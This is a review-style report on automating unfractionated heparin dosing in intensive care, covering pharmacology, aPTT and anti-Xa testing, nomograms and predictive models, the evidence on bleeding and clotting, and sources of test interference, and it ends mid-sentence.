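# Automated Heparin Dosing in Intensive Care: Risks, Evidence and Clinical Caution

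## How heparin works and how its dose is controlled

Heparin is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. Doctors have used it since the 1930s, and manufacturers still extract it from pig and cattle tissue. The extract is a mixture of sugar chains of many lengths, called unfractionated heparin to distinguish it from newer products with shorter chains. In intensive care, "heparin" normally means this mixture, given continuously into a vein.

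Too much heparin causes bleeding, too little lets clots form or grow, and a dose that suits one patient may be badly wrong for another. Staff therefore repeatedly measure the drug's effect and adjust the dose, usually by a written rule. Because such a rule turns a blood result into a dose, it is an obvious candidate for automation. Over the past few decades, researchers and hospitals have tried to use computers to do the arithmetic, then to predict how a patient will respond, and in some research to choose the dose itself. How much of this can be safely automated depends first on how the drug behaves.

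### Action and elimination

Blood clots when a series of enzymes, the clotting factors, activate one another. Near the end of the series, factor Xa (the "a" stands for activated) produces thrombin, and thrombin turns a dissolved protein, fibrinogen, into the fibrin strands that hold a clot together. Blood also contains antithrombin, which slowly inhibits both enzymes. Heparin works mainly by attaching to antithrombin and changing its shape. According to *The Changing Landscape of Anticoagulation in Pediatric Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation*, this makes antithrombin about a thousand times more efficient.

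Heparin attaches to antithrombin through a particular run of five sugar units, which only about a third of heparin chains contain. *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions* explains that chain length also matters. A chain can block factor Xa by binding antithrombin alone, but to block thrombin it must bind antithrombin and thrombin at once, which takes at least about 18 units. The average chain has about 45, so ordinary heparin blocks both enzymes. Heparin keeps an existing clot from growing while the body breaks it down, but does not dissolve the clot itself.

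*Updates on Anticoagulation and Laboratory Tools for Therapy Monitoring* describes two routes by which the body removes heparin, a fast one that fills up and a much slower one that does not. On the fast route, cells lining the blood vessels and scavenger cells called macrophages take up heparin and break it down. Once these cells are full, the slow route clears more of the dose, so the half-life, the time the amount in the blood takes to halve, grows with the dose. Deranged Physiology's *Unfractionated and low molecular weight heparin*, a teaching page for intensive care doctors, gives half-lives of 30 minutes after 25 units per kilogram of body weight, 60 minutes after 100 units and 150 minutes after 400.

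At usual doses, heparin's half-life is 60 to 90 minutes, which is short for an anticoagulant. If the half-life is one hour, an eighth of the drug remains three hours after a nurse stops the pump. As the fast clearance route nears its limit, a 20% higher infusion rate raises the blood level by more than 20%. A dosing rule that assumes the blood level rises in proportion to the infusion rate will therefore underestimate the effect of an increase at high doses.

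Proteins other than antithrombin add a larger uncertainty. Heparin chains have a strong negative charge, so they stick to positively charged proteins and surfaces, where they cannot act on antithrombin. Arachchillage, Vinayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Transitioning of Patients from Direct-Acting Oral Anticoagulant to Heparin*, point out that infection and inflammation raise the levels of many of these proteins, including fibrinogen. Many intensive care patients have infection or inflammation, so two people of the same weight can respond quite differently to the same dose, and one person's response can change as the illness gets better or worse. *Analysis of aPTT predictors after unfractionated heparin administration in intensive care units* reports that fewer than half of patients consistently reach the target blood result after starting heparin.

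Clinicians use the term "heparin resistance" when a patient needs unusually high doses. *Management of Therapeutic-intensity Unfractionated Heparin*, a critical review, argues against the term on the grounds that true resistance would mean no dose works, whereas in practice a larger dose nearly always does.

### Why intensive care still uses it

Most patients who need an anticoagulant now get low-molecular-weight heparin or a direct oral anticoagulant, which are simpler to use than unfractionated heparin. Low-molecular-weight heparin, the short-chain version, is injected under the skin once or twice a day, and its effect is predictable enough that most patients need no monitoring. Direct oral anticoagulants are tablets with fixed doses. Both last longer in the body than unfractionated heparin, and Arachchillage and colleagues list half-lives of 5 to 17 hours for the tablets. This is convenient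 at home but hazardous for a patient who may need an emergency operation.

Heparin also has an antidote, protamine, a positively charged protein that binds and neutralizes it at a dose of roughly 1 milligram per 100 units of heparin. Reversibility alone would not decide the choice of drug, since the tablets have antidotes too, but few drugs combine it with such a short half-life.

Kidney failure is another reason. The kidneys remove low-molecular-weight heparin and a good part of some of the tablets, so these can build up when the kidneys fail, whereas cells elsewhere clear most of an ordinary heparin dose. (At higher doses the kidneys may matter more: *Personalized prediction of aPTT responses to unfractionated heparin for ICU patients* (2026) describes a shift towards excretion in the urine.)

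Heparin is also used in dialysis, heart-lung machines and extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body for days or weeks. All three pass blood over artificial surfaces that make it clot. Until recently every ECMO patient received heparin, which *The Changing Landscape of Anticoagulation* attributes to long experience with the drug, the availability of protamine to reverse it, and the lack of a better alternative. Doctors now increasingly use other anticoagulants for ECMO.

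### The tests

Clinicians usually adjust the heparin dose using the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), the number of seconds a patient's plasma takes to clot in a laboratory test. The laboratory spins the cells out of a blood sample, then adds a substance that triggers clotting and the fats and calcium that clotting requires. Heparin lengthens the aPTT. The conventional target is 1.5 to 2.5 times the normal value, which dates back to a 1972 study of 234 patients. Hospitals convert this target into a range in seconds, called the therapeutic range, and call results below it subtherapeutic and results above it supratherapeutic.

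The anti-Xa assay measures heparin more directly. The laboratory adds factor Xa to the plasma, together with a chemical that releases color when factor Xa cuts it. The more heparin the sample contains, the less factor Xa remains active and the weaker the color. The usual therapeutic range is 0.3 to 0.7 international units per milliliter. Critical illness can distort either test, and the two can give conflicting results for the same patient.

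A third test, the activated clotting time, is used mostly in the operating room. It is run on whole blood at the bedside and works even at very high heparin levels. *Perioperative hemostatic management of patients with type A aortic dissection* gives a normal value of 80 to 100 seconds and a target above 480 seconds for patients on the heart-lung machine, which usually takes 300 to 500 units of heparin per kilogram to reach. The infusions discussed in the rest of this report use far less heparin, and the test is a poor guide to dosing them.

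### The control loop

SUNY Downstate's *High-Dose Adult IV Heparin Nomogram Order Form* (2026), a paper form for intensive care, shows the usual procedure at a teaching hospital in Brooklyn. It covers patients with a clot in a deep vein or the lungs, or with a mechanical heart valve. Its therapeutic range is an aPTT of 60 to 90 seconds.

Treatment starts with an optional bolus, a single dose of 80 units per kilogram over three minutes, followed by an infusion at 18 units per kilogram per hour. For a 75-kilogram patient, that is 6,000 units and then 1,350 units an hour. The bolus occupies proteins that would otherwise bind the heparin infused in the first hours. Six hours later, a nurse draws blood for an aPTT. If the result is 50 seconds, which is too low, the nurse follows the table on the form, called a nomogram, and raises the rate by 150 units an hour for a patient of this weight. The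 nurse takes another sample six hours after the change. If a result is above 100 seconds, the nurse stops the pump for an hour and restarts it at a lower rate. After two results in a row within the range, sampling drops to every 12 hours. Each adjustment is recorded by hand on a flowsheet, with the old dose, the new dose and the initials of two nurses.

The six-hour wait is based on heparin's half-life of 60 to 90 minutes. After a change of rate, the blood level takes about four half-lives, or four to six hours, to come close to its new value. A sample taken much earlier would partly reflect the bolus and could look adequate while the level was falling. Six hours is still a convention, and the label for Pfizer's *Heparin Sodium* recommends an aPTT about every four hours at the start.

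Laboratory processing adds another delay. According to *Management of Therapeutic-intensity Unfractionated Heparin*, either test can be ready within an hour if the hospital works to speed it up. Even at that speed, a patient whose dose keeps needing correction has blood drawn at about 6, 13 and 20 hours. This gives three measurements in the first day after the baseline, each an hour old when someone acts on it, and the aPTT is unknown between them. A second increase ordered before the first has taken full effect can push the level above the target range. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also highlights infrequent observations and a delayed response in heparin dosing, which constrain a program as much as a nurse.

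Heparin dosing has no sensor in routine use comparable to the continuous glucose sensor, which allows automated systems to adjust insulin quickly. The system in *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* read a glucose sensor, calculated a new infusion rate every 12 minutes and set the pump wirelessly, making thirty adjustments in the time between two heparin samples. *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements* (Leelarathna, English and colleagues, 2013) tested the approach in intensive care in a small trial, which randomized 24 critically ill adults to automated control or the local insulin protocol.

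### Degrees of automation

"Automated heparin dosing" can mean anything from a spreadsheet to a fully automatic pump. The least automated version is the paper nomogram, where staff find the right row, multiply, round the result and program the pump. It is in everyday use, as the Downstate form of April 2026 shows.

A calculator puts the same kind of rule into software. Northern Light Health's *Heparin PowerPlan Updates and Heparin Calculators* (2022) describes one inside a hospital group's electronic record, with a table to use when the calculator is down. VUMC News' *Heparin protocol changes coming Feb 5* (2025) announced Vanderbilt University Medical Center's move of its nurse-managed protocol into the electronic chart where nurses record doses. These tools are also in ordinary use. They do the arithmetic but don't change the medical reasoning behind the table. Turning a table into software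 does force someone to close its gaps, such as the one in the Downstate form, which has a row for 91 to 99 seconds and another for above 100 but none for exactly 100.

Heart surgeons have had a device that calculates heparin doses, the Hepcon, since the 1990s. In PARAGON-A, a trial in patients with acute coronary syndromes (heart attacks and unstable angina), a computer algorithm adjusted the infusion using bedside aPTT results. *An Automated Strategy for Bedside aPTT Determination and Unfractionated Heparin Infusion Adjustment* reported on the trial's 1,275 heparin patients in 2002. Researchers are still working on better formulas. Inova's *Therapeutic Initial Heparin Dosing for Patients With Clots or Certain Heart Conditions* is a registered trial of a first dose calculated from sex, weight and kidney function instead of weight alone.

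Software with a predictive model estimates how an individual patient will respond to heparin. *A machine learning model for personalised heparin dosing optimisation in hospitalised patients*, by Masood, Barras and colleagues, describes a model built on hospital records from Queensland. The model predicts the aPTT that each of 140 combinations of bolus and infusion rate would produce, then selects doses with a predicted aPTT close to 85 seconds. Software of this kind is decision support, so a clinician can accept, change or ignore its advice.

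InsightRX (2024) announced what it called the first commercial precision dosing model for heparin. Pharmacists at Flagstaff Medical Center in Arizona can use it to simulate the effect of a recommended dose before they verify the prescription. The announcement is good evidence that hospitals can buy the software, but its only support for better patient outcomes is the hospital group's expectation that they will improve.

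Machine learning models trained on patient records are further from routine use. An NHS summary of *Systematic review of machine learning models for personalised dosing of heparin* reports that the review found none ready for it, and newer work has not changed that conclusion. The Queensland model has not yet been externally validated, meaning tested on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. After that, its developers plan a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but the treating staff do not see its output. A deep learning model from August 2026 was tested externally, and *Development and validation of a deep learning model to predict heparin response* reports that its accuracy fell modestly in that test. Its developers present it as a complement to clinical judgment.

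A computer can also learn a policy, which is a rule that assigns a dose decision to each state a patient may be in. It does this by scoring the results of past decisions. One scheme gives a full point for an aPTT inside the target range and less, down to minus one, the further outside it falls. Because the score adds up over the whole treatment, a policy can in principle favor a smaller increase now to avoid an overshoot twelve hours later. A model that predicts only the next aPTT cannot take that later effect into account. *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies* (2024) describes a policy learned entirely from existing records. Learned heparin policies are still a research subject, and no hospital appears to treat patients with one.

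In closed-loop dosing, the system measures the drug's effect and adjusts the infusion without anyone approving each step. *Integrated Patient Management and Control System for Medication Delivery* (Valcke et al., 2010), a patent application, describes a fairly complete design. An automatic sampler supplies blood for the aPTT, each result updates a mathematical model of the patient, and a processor calculates the next infusion rate and the best time for the next sample. As of late 2026, no closed-loop heparin system appears to be on the market or to have a published trial in patients.

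## The harm done by too much and too little heparin

Nomograms, predictive models and closed-loop pumps are all designed to bring blood test results into the therapeutic range. This helps patients only if results inside the range mean fewer bleeds and clots. Doctors have worked on that assumption since the 1970s, but the evidence is patchy, and weaker for high results than for low ones.

### Bleeding

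The usual definition of major bleeding comes from the International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis (ISTH), and *Impact of Anemia Management on Bleeding Outcomes in Anticoagulated Patients* gives it in full. A bleed counts as major if it kills the patient, causes symptoms in a critical area or organ, lowers hemoglobin by at least 20 grams per liter, or leads to a transfusion of two or more units of blood. Critical areas include the skull, spine, eye, sac around the heart and space behind the abdominal cavity. Even a fairly small bleed inside the skull or around the heart can kill, because the trapped blood presses on the organ.

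Halawi, Sabawi and colleagues (2024), in *Bleeding outcomes in critically ill patients on heparin with discordant aPTT*, studied 264 critically ill patients on heparin infusions at a single center. About one in ten had a major bleed during the infusion or in the 24 hours after it ended. The risk was 14% in patients whose aPTT and anti-Xa results disagreed at least once and 5% in the rest.

Patients on ECMO bleed far more. *Association of anti‐factor Xa‐guided anticoagulation with hemorrhage during ECMO support* pooled studies of 2,293 ECMO patients in which heparin was the main anticoagulant. The pooled rate of major bleeding was 36% across the six studies that reported it, with individual studies ranging from 19% to 57%. The pooled rate of bleeding in the brain was 10% across the eleven studies that reported it.

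*Anti-Xa activity and hemorrhagic events under extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)* (Descamps, Moussa and colleagues, 2021) describes 121 ECMO patients in six French intensive care units. Thirty-five had a serious bleed, typically three days after ECMO began. The most common sites were where a tube entered a blood vessel (14 patients) and the brain (nine). Eight patients died of the bleeding. Within 30 days, 17 of the 35 had died, compared with 20 of the other 86.

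Rates like these depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Argatroban versus heparin in patients without heparin-induced thrombocytopenia*, 81% of 78 heparin-treated ECMO patients had major bleeding by the study's full definition, but only 15% had a bleed that counted as major because of where in the body it occurred.

Heparin is also only one cause of bleeding, and perfect dosing would not prevent bleeds from other causes. Lauzier, Arnold and colleagues (2012), in *In medical-surgical ICU patients, major bleeding is common but independent of heparin*, studied patients on preventive heparin, which is given in much smaller doses, and found no link between the heparin and the bleeding. For patients on ECMO, Descamps and colleagues point to low platelet counts and the loss of von Willebrand factor, a protein that helps platelets stick to a wound.

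### Clots and blocked circuits

With too little heparin, a clot in a leg vein can grow, or a piece can break off and lodge in the lungs (a pulmonary embolism). The review *Anti-Xa assays* (2019) describes a 1960 trial in which half of the untreated patients had another pulmonary embolism and none of those given heparin did. The trial is strong evidence for giving heparin, but it doesn't show how much is enough.

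On ECMO, clots can also clog the machine's oxygenator until staff have to replace it. Of the 121 French patients, 28 had a clotting complication, including 11 clots in deep veins, ten strokes and six oxygenator replacements. Eight patients had both bleeding and clotting, and clotting was equally common, at 23%, in patients who bled and those who did not. The patients who bled therefore cannot simply be classed as overdosed, or those who clotted as underdosed.

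### Heparin-induced thrombocytopenia

Heparin can cause harm even when the dose is correct. In heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, the immune system makes antibodies against heparin bound to platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. The antibodies activate platelets, so the platelet count falls while clots form in arteries and veins. *Heparin-induced thrombocytopenia*, a review, describes a typical fall of half or more, 5 to 14 days into treatment. Changing the dose does not correct the condition, so clinicians have to stop heparin altogether and usually switch to another anticoagulant, such as argatroban or bivalirudin.

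Heparin-induced thrombocytopenia is rare in intensive care, affecting about four or five patients in every thousand, according to *Anticoagulants beyond coagulation*. It is also easy to miss. About half of intensive care patients have a low platelet count at some point, and this reaction accounts for fewer than 1% of those cases, according to *Consequences of suspected heparin-induced thrombocytopenia in the ICU* (Ostermann, McIntyre and colleagues, 2012).

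The case report *Heparin resistance as the harbinger of heparin-induced thrombocytopenia in acute pulmonary embolism* describes a patient whose aPTT stayed too low during a heparin infusion. Staff correctly followed the nomogram and raised the infusion step by step to 1,850 units an hour. The aPTT never settled in the target range, and the patient's circulation became unstable on days 3 and 6. The apparent resistance was an early sign of an immune reaction to heparin, and each increase supplied more of the drug that was causing it. A program that used only the aPTT would have made the same increases.

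### Low results and new clots

The conventional aPTT range comes from *A Prospective Study of the Value of Monitoring Heparin Treatment* (Basu, Gallus and colleagues, 1972). Five of the 162 patients treated for venous clots had a recurrence. Those five had lower aPTTs than the others on similar amounts of heparin, and nobody whose average aPTT was in the range had a recurrence. Hospitals still use this range as a target, although it is based on only five recurrences.

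Later trials seemed to confirm the lower limit. *Optimal therapeutic level of heparin therapy in patients with venous thrombosis* (1992) cited "firm evidence" that patients who did not exceed it had unacceptably high rates of recurrence.

The link between low early activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT) results and recurrent clots may depend largely on the starting dose of heparin. Smythe, Priziola and colleagues (2016), in *Guidance for the practical management of the heparin anticoagulants in the treatment*, attribute the link to after-the-fact analyses of trials that gave 30,000 units a day or less. Anand, Ginsberg and colleagues (1996), in *The Relation Between the Activated Partial Thromboplastin Time Response and Recurrence*, pooled five studies that started at 30,000 units a day or more. Clots recurred in 6.3% of patients with low early aPTT results and 7% of the others. The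 confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.2 to 4.0, which is too wide to rule out a large difference in either direction.

*Recurrent Venous Thrombosis and Heparin Therapy* (Anand, Bates and colleagues, 1999), a larger analysis, combined three trials that used a similar starting dose. For comparison, the Downstate form's starting rate gives a 75-kilogram patient 32,400 units a day. Thrombosis recurred in 11 of 163 patients (6.7%) whose aPTT stayed low through the first 24 hours, and in 38 of 723 (5.3%) whose aPTT was adequate. The odds ratio was 1.30, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.63, so even a doubling of the risk remains possible, but the very large effect that earlier trials had suggested is unlikely.

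A low aPTT can also wrongly suggest that a patient needs more heparin. In *A Randomized Trial Comparing Activated Thromboplastin Time With Heparin Assay*, Levine, Hirsh and colleagues randomized 131 patients who needed unusually large doses to have their heparin adjusted by either the aPTT or the anti-Xa assay. The anti-Xa group received less heparin, and its average aPTT stayed below the therapeutic range, but 3 of its 65 patients had a recurrence, compared with 4 of 66 in the aPTT group. The trial is too small to prove the two approaches equal, but it gives no sign that giving more heparin to raise the aPTT helped.

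In its May 2026 guidance, the ISTH still advises reaching the target within 24 hours, on the grounds that patients who miss it have more recurrences. It also acknowledges that few studies have validated the target against patient outcomes (summarized by Marks and Bessada, 2026, in *Antithrombotic Literature Updates*).

### High results and bleeding

Evidence for the upper limit was weak from the start. In the 1972 study, the 19 patients who bled had about the same average dose and aPTT as those who did not.

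The 1992 study was a randomized trial in which 199 patients received either heparin alone or heparin with warfarin, an anticoagulant tablet that also lengthens the aPTT. Supratherapeutic results occurred in 69 of 99 patients on both drugs and 24 of 100 on heparin alone, but bleeding occurred in 9% and 12% respectively. The paper calls the earlier evidence of harm above the upper limit weak, and concludes from its own results that high aPTTs are not associated with bleeding.

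That conclusion goes further than the data support. Only about 21 bleeds occurred in the trial. Many of the high aPTT results reflected warfarin as well as heparin, and the protocol lowered the heparin dose in response, so a high aPTT did not necessarily mean a lot of heparin in the blood. The trial is good evidence that a moderately high aPTT is not an emergency in this kind of patient, but it provides little evidence about very high levels or about people who already have a reason to bleed.

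Smythe and colleagues call the evidence for monitoring "surprisingly weak" and describe FIDO, a trial that treated patients without it. Patients received heparin injections under the skin, in fixed doses based on weight. Clots recurred within three months in 3.8% of them, compared with 3.4% of patients on low-molecular-weight heparin, and 1.1% had major bleeding, compared with 1.4%. The investigators took one blood sample on day 3, which a laboratory analyzed after the trial. None of the heparin patients with a major bleed had an aPTT above 85 seconds, and none of those with a recurrence had a low aPTT. But only about 1% of the patients had major bleeding, which shows how different they were from patients in intensive care.

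In sicker patients, higher heparin levels do seem to be linked to bleeding. Descamps and colleagues found an average anti-Xa level of 0.38 units per milliliter in ECMO patients who bled and 0.33 in those who did not. After they adjusted for severity of illness, hospital and heart-assist devices, the risk of bleeding rose by roughly a third for each extra 0.1 units. The level was still a poor predictor of bleeding. The best cutoff, an average of 0.46, identified fewer than half of the patients who bled, and the typical result at the time of the bleed was 0.33, near the bottom of the usual range.

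Studies of patients on ECMO conflict on whether a higher aPTT is associated with more bleeding. *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation (ECMO)-Associated Coagulopathy in Adults* cites a retrospective study of 149 patients in which it was. *Efficacy and safety of argatroban in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome* reports no correlation between bleeding and the number of aPTT results above 75 seconds, or between clots and the number below 50 seconds.

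### Time in therapeutic range

A single early result is a crude measure of control, so recent studies use time in therapeutic range. Researchers draw a straight line between consecutive test results and count the hours for which the line lies inside the range. For example, if the range is 60 to 85 seconds and the aPTT is 50 at hour 6 and 80 at hour 12, the line crosses 60 at hour 8, so four of the six hours count.

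In *Impact of time in therapeutic range (TTR) within the first 72 h*, Ifergan, Loutati and colleagues (2025) measured time in therapeutic range for 203 patients with pulmonary embolism in a cardiac intensive care unit in Jerusalem. All had stable blood pressure on arrival but signs of heart strain and injury. Although staff followed a standard protocol built into the electronic record, control was still poor. Over the first 72 hours, patients averaged 25% of the time in range, 57% below it and 18% above it.

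The nine patients who died within 30 days had averaged 9.5% of the time in range, compared with 25.3% for the survivors. By one year, 16 patients had died, and the averages were 12.9% for them and 25.6% for the survivors. When the researchers adjusted for age, cancer and albumin (a blood protein that falls in serious illness), time in range no longer predicted death at one year. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.986 for each percentage point, or about 0.75 (interval 0.43 to 1.32) for a 20-point improvement, so the study could have missed a real benefit.

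Ifergan and colleagues also looked for a cutoff that would identify patients at risk. Of those who were in range at least 21.5% of the time, 96.8% survived the year, which is not much higher than the 92% of all patients who did.

Mahmud, Klimatcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes Associated with Time in Therapeutic Range for Patients Receiving Intravenous Unfractionated*, had far more data, from 4,773 admissions at one center, not all to intensive care. They compared 2,939 admissions monitored by aPTT with 1,834 monitored by anti-Xa:

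| | aPTT | anti-Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Median time in range | 41.6% | 56.1% |
| New clots | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| Major bleeding | 33.3% | 31.6% |

The difference in clots was statistically significant, but the difference in bleeding was not. Better control may not explain the difference in clots, because the study was retrospective and did not randomly assign patients to a test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Time in range also means something different for each test. *Pleiotropic Effects of Heparin and its Monitoring in the Clinical Practice* cites a meta-analysis of ten studies, with more than 6,500 cases, in which the choice of test made no clear difference to clots (risk ratio 0.99) or bleeding (1.03).

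Sutton, Tellor and colleagues (2021) found no clear benefit from faster control in 204 critically ill, obese patients with pulmonary embolism (*Evaluation of Time to Therapeutic Anticoagulation and Associated Outcomes in Critically Ill*). Patients who reached the therapeutic range within 24 hours had more of their later results in range than those who took longer (66.7% against 50%), but also more above it (20.9% against 11.3%). Deaths did not differ detectably. Significant bleeding occurred in 15.2% of the early group and 10.9% of the late group, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a study of this size.

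### Why sicker patients distort the comparison

Severe illness can cause both poor control and poor outcomes. Inflammation blunts the response to heparin, as does antithrombin deficiency, which is common in critical illness. Liver disease can lengthen the aPTT even before heparin is given. The same patients are more likely to bleed, clot or die for reasons unrelated to the dose. In the French ECMO study, the patients who bled had been more severely ill on admission. A comparison of well-controlled and poorly controlled patients is therefore partly a comparison of less sick and sicker ones. Statistical adjustment helps only as far as the records show how sick each patient was.

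Clinicians' decisions can also make a low dose of heparin look more dangerous than it is. *Bleeding and Thrombotic Risk in Low Dose Heparin Infusion* compared patients on a low-intensity protocol with patients on the standard one. Doctors had given less heparin to people they expected to bleed, and 24.1% of the low-intensity group had bled before, compared with 12.8% of the standard group.

Bleeding can also affect how much heparin a patient gets. In *Major Bleeding in Adults Undergoing Peripheral Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation (ECMO)*, staff treated major bleeding mainly by lowering the heparin dose and transfusing blood. If a study averages test results over the whole stay, a patient who bled will therefore seem to have had too little heparin. Descamps and colleagues avoided this by using only results from before the bleed.

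Patients treated to the same aPTT target can still bleed at different rates. *A safety comparison of heparin and argatroban anticoagulation* reports on 63 COVID-19 patients on ECMO at a hospital that switched from heparin to argatroban and kept the aPTT target at 45 to 60 seconds. Life-threatening bleeding fell from 35.7% to 10.2%. Each percentage represents only five patients, and other care may have changed between the two periods, so this is weak evidence that argatroban is safer. It does illustrate that bleeding depends on more than the aPTT.

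### Aiming an algorithm at a laboratory number

Developers have a practical reason to judge a dosing algorithm by blood results. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to detect a fall in major bleeding from 10% to 8%, by a standard sample-size calculation. It would need only about 50 in each group to detect a 15-point rise in time in range, given the spread that Ifergan and colleagues recorded. The smaller trial is much easier to run, but a good result from it would not show whether fewer patients bleed or clot.

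How an algorithm scores its errors also matters, because many measures treat errors in either direction as equally bad. One is mean absolute error, the average distance in seconds between a predicted and an actual aPTT. If the target range is 60 to 85 seconds, a symmetric score penalizes an aPTT of 50 in a patient with a new pulmonary embolism as much as an aPTT of 95 in a patient two days out from brain surgery, because both are 10 seconds outside the range. Most clinicians would weigh the two differently, accepting some extra risk of bleeding to keep the first patient's clot from growing and some extra risk of clotting to avoid bleeding in the second patient's brain.

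Software can easily give different weights to the harms of too much and too little heparin, but the studies so far don't show what those weights should be. They suggest that an adequate dose in the first day matters for venous clots, and that lower levels may be safer on ECMO. None gives a reliable figure for the harm done by a clotting time 10 seconds too long or too short. For now, hospitals weigh the two harms when they choose a target range. In a survey of 142 specialists (Gouin-Thibault, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025, *Results of an international survey on the management of therapeutic-intensity unfractionated heparin*), the most common anti-Xa target was 0.3 to 0.7 for venous clots but 0.3 to 0.5 for patients on ECMO and similar devices. An algorithm trained toward a single range for everyone would not account for this difference.

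A low aPTT normally calls for more heparin, but if the platelet count is also falling, the right dose may be none. A falling hemoglobin may mean the patient is bleeding even though the aPTT looks normal. Software that raises doses should check platelets and hemoglobin, and it should stop adjusting the dose and hand the decision to a clinician when either drops sharply or when a patient needs far more heparin than expected.

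## Why the blood tests can mislead a dosing rule

A dosing program uses a test result as a measure of how strongly heparin is acting in the patient. If something other than heparin has changed the result, the program can follow its rule correctly and still choose the wrong dose. A nurse following a paper nomogram can make the same mistake, but the nurse may have heard that the patient took apixaban yesterday or remember drawing the sample close to the heparin line. A program has that information only if someone has recorded it in a form it can use.

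### What else changes the aPTT

The aPTT depends on several clotting factors, so a change in any of them can alter it. Inflammation raises factor VIII, which makes plasma clot faster. *Management of Therapeutic-intensity Unfractionated Heparin* explains that this shortens the aPTT and makes it less sensitive to heparin. The patient then appears underdosed, so the rule raises the infusion rate.

Inflammation can also lengthen the aPTT because the liver releases C-reactive protein, which slows clotting in the test tube with certain reagents. The same illness could therefore make a heparin dose look too small in one hospital and too large in another.

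A lupus anticoagulant is an antibody that lengthens the aPTT by interfering with the fats in the test. Despite the name, people who have one tend to form clots. If such a patient starts with an aPTT of 55 seconds and the target is 60 to 90, a very small heparin dose will bring the result into range. The rule will then hold the infusion at that dose, even though the patient may need much more.

A shortage of clotting factors lengthens the aPTT too. *Viscoelastic point-of-care testing for monitoring unfractionated heparin in critically ill patients* points out that the loss of a single factor can be enough. Shortages can result from liver failure, heavy blood loss, warfarin or disseminated intravascular coagulation, in which widespread clotting uses the factors up. The right response depends on the cause. A lack of factor XII lengthens the aPTT without causing bleeding, so cutting the heparin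 dose leaves the patient undertreated. A patient with liver failure may be at risk of bleeding, and a lower dose may be wise, but the aPTT is a poor guide to how much heparin is in that patient's blood.

An aPTT taken before the first dose will reveal a lupus anticoagulant or an existing shortage of clotting factors, but not a shortage that develops later, such as on the fourth day of treatment.

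### What else changes the anti-Xa result

The anti-Xa assay avoids most of these problems because the laboratory supplies the factor Xa and measures only how much of it the plasma blocks. One drawback is that apixaban, rivaroxaban and edoxaban block factor Xa directly, and an assay calibrated for heparin measures their effect as if it were heparin's.

Suppose a patient who took apixaban yesterday has a true heparin level of 0.15 units per milliliter, and the leftover apixaban adds 0.35 to the reading. The reading of 0.50 is in the middle of the usual range, so the rule leaves the infusion unchanged. The apixaban gives some protection at first, but as it wears off, the patient is left with too little of either drug, and a rule that has switched to sampling every 12 hours will be slow to correct this. If the leftover apixaban pushes the reading above 0.7, the rule cuts a heparin dose that is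 already too low.

When patients switch from a factor Xa inhibitor tablet to heparin, hospitals can use the aPTT until the tablet has cleared, or keep the anti-Xa assay and add special instructions. *Comparison of Managing Factor Xa Inhibitor to Unfractionated Heparin Transitions by aPTT* (2022) set out to compare these approaches because there was inadequate data on which was better. The ISTH has since issued practical recommendations for the switch in *How to deal with interference on heparin anti-Xa activity* (2025).

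Discolored plasma can cause the opposite error. The assay measures color, and more color indicates less heparin. Bilirubin, the yellow pigment that builds up in liver failure, and hemoglobin from burst red cells both absorb some of the light the instrument uses. High levels of either can make the heparin result falsely low, by an amount that depends on the instrument and reagent, and the rule then raises the dose. Patients on ECMO are especially prone to this error because the pump can damage red cells.

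Low antithrombin is another problem, because heparin works mainly through antithrombin. Some assay kits add antithrombin to the sample. *Pleiotropic Effects of Heparin and its Monitoring in the Clinical Practice* notes that a kit without added antithrombin may underestimate the amount of heparin when the patient's antithrombin falls below about half of normal. A kit with added antithrombin measures the drug accurately but does not show that the patient lacks the protein the drug needs. The result without added antithrombin is arguably more relevant to dosing, although *Management of Therapeutic-intensity Unfractionated Heparin* found no hard data behind the threshold of half of normal.

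Kits also differ in whether they contain dextran sulfate, which frees heparin bound to proteins. Some of that binding happens in the tube after the blood is drawn, and undoing it makes the result more accurate. But dextran sulfate also frees heparin that was bound, and therefore inactive, in the patient. According to Gouin-Thibault and colleagues, results with and without it can differ by more than 50%, enough to change the dosing decision in up to 46% of patients. Only about half of the specialists in their survey knew of the difference.

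The effect is largest after heart surgery, when doctors give protamine to neutralize the heparin. *Management of Therapeutic-intensity Unfractionated Heparin* cites a study in which 77% of these patients' test results showed too little heparin to measure when the kit lacked dextran sulfate, compared with 6% when the kit contained it.

### Bad samples

Even an accurate assay can mislead if the sample doesn't represent the patient's circulating blood. Blood drawn through a catheter that has carried heparin, or from a vein just downstream of the infusion, can contain far more heparin than the rest of the patient's blood. The measured clotting time may be well above 100 seconds, and a typical nomogram then stops the pump for an hour. A sudden jump to a very high result after several stable ones, with no change in dose, should prompt a repeat sample from another site before anyone changes the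 infusion.

Processing delays cause smaller errors in the other direction. Platelets in the tube release platelet factor 4, which neutralizes heparin, so an old sample can show less heparin than the patient has. Under the ISTH's 2026 guidance, as Marks and Bessada summarize it, laboratories should spin the blood within an hour of collection and test it within ten minutes of spinning, or an hour at most. But in the society's survey, the longest acceptable wait before spinning ranged from 30 minutes to six hours.

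A pause in the infusion can also make a blood test misleading. If staff stop the pump for an hour during a scan and draw blood just before restarting it, a patient with a heparin half-life of one hour will have lost half the drug. An anti-Xa level that is usually 0.5 will read as 0.25, and the rule will raise an infusion rate that was correct. A program can avoid this error if it receives the actual time of the draw and the pump's record of when it was running, but it cannot detect the pause from only the prescribed rate and the time the laboratory reported the result.

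### Matching seconds to heparin activity

Laboratories use aPTT reagents from different manufacturers, which contain different fats and clotting activators. The same plasma can give different results in two laboratories, so a target range in seconds applies only to a particular reagent and instrument. The American College of Chest Physicians recommended that each laboratory set its own range by finding the aPTT times that correspond to an anti-Xa level of 0.3 to 0.7.

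To do this, the laboratory runs both tests on samples from patients receiving heparin, plots the results against each other and fits a line. Suppose that, in one hospital, the line is

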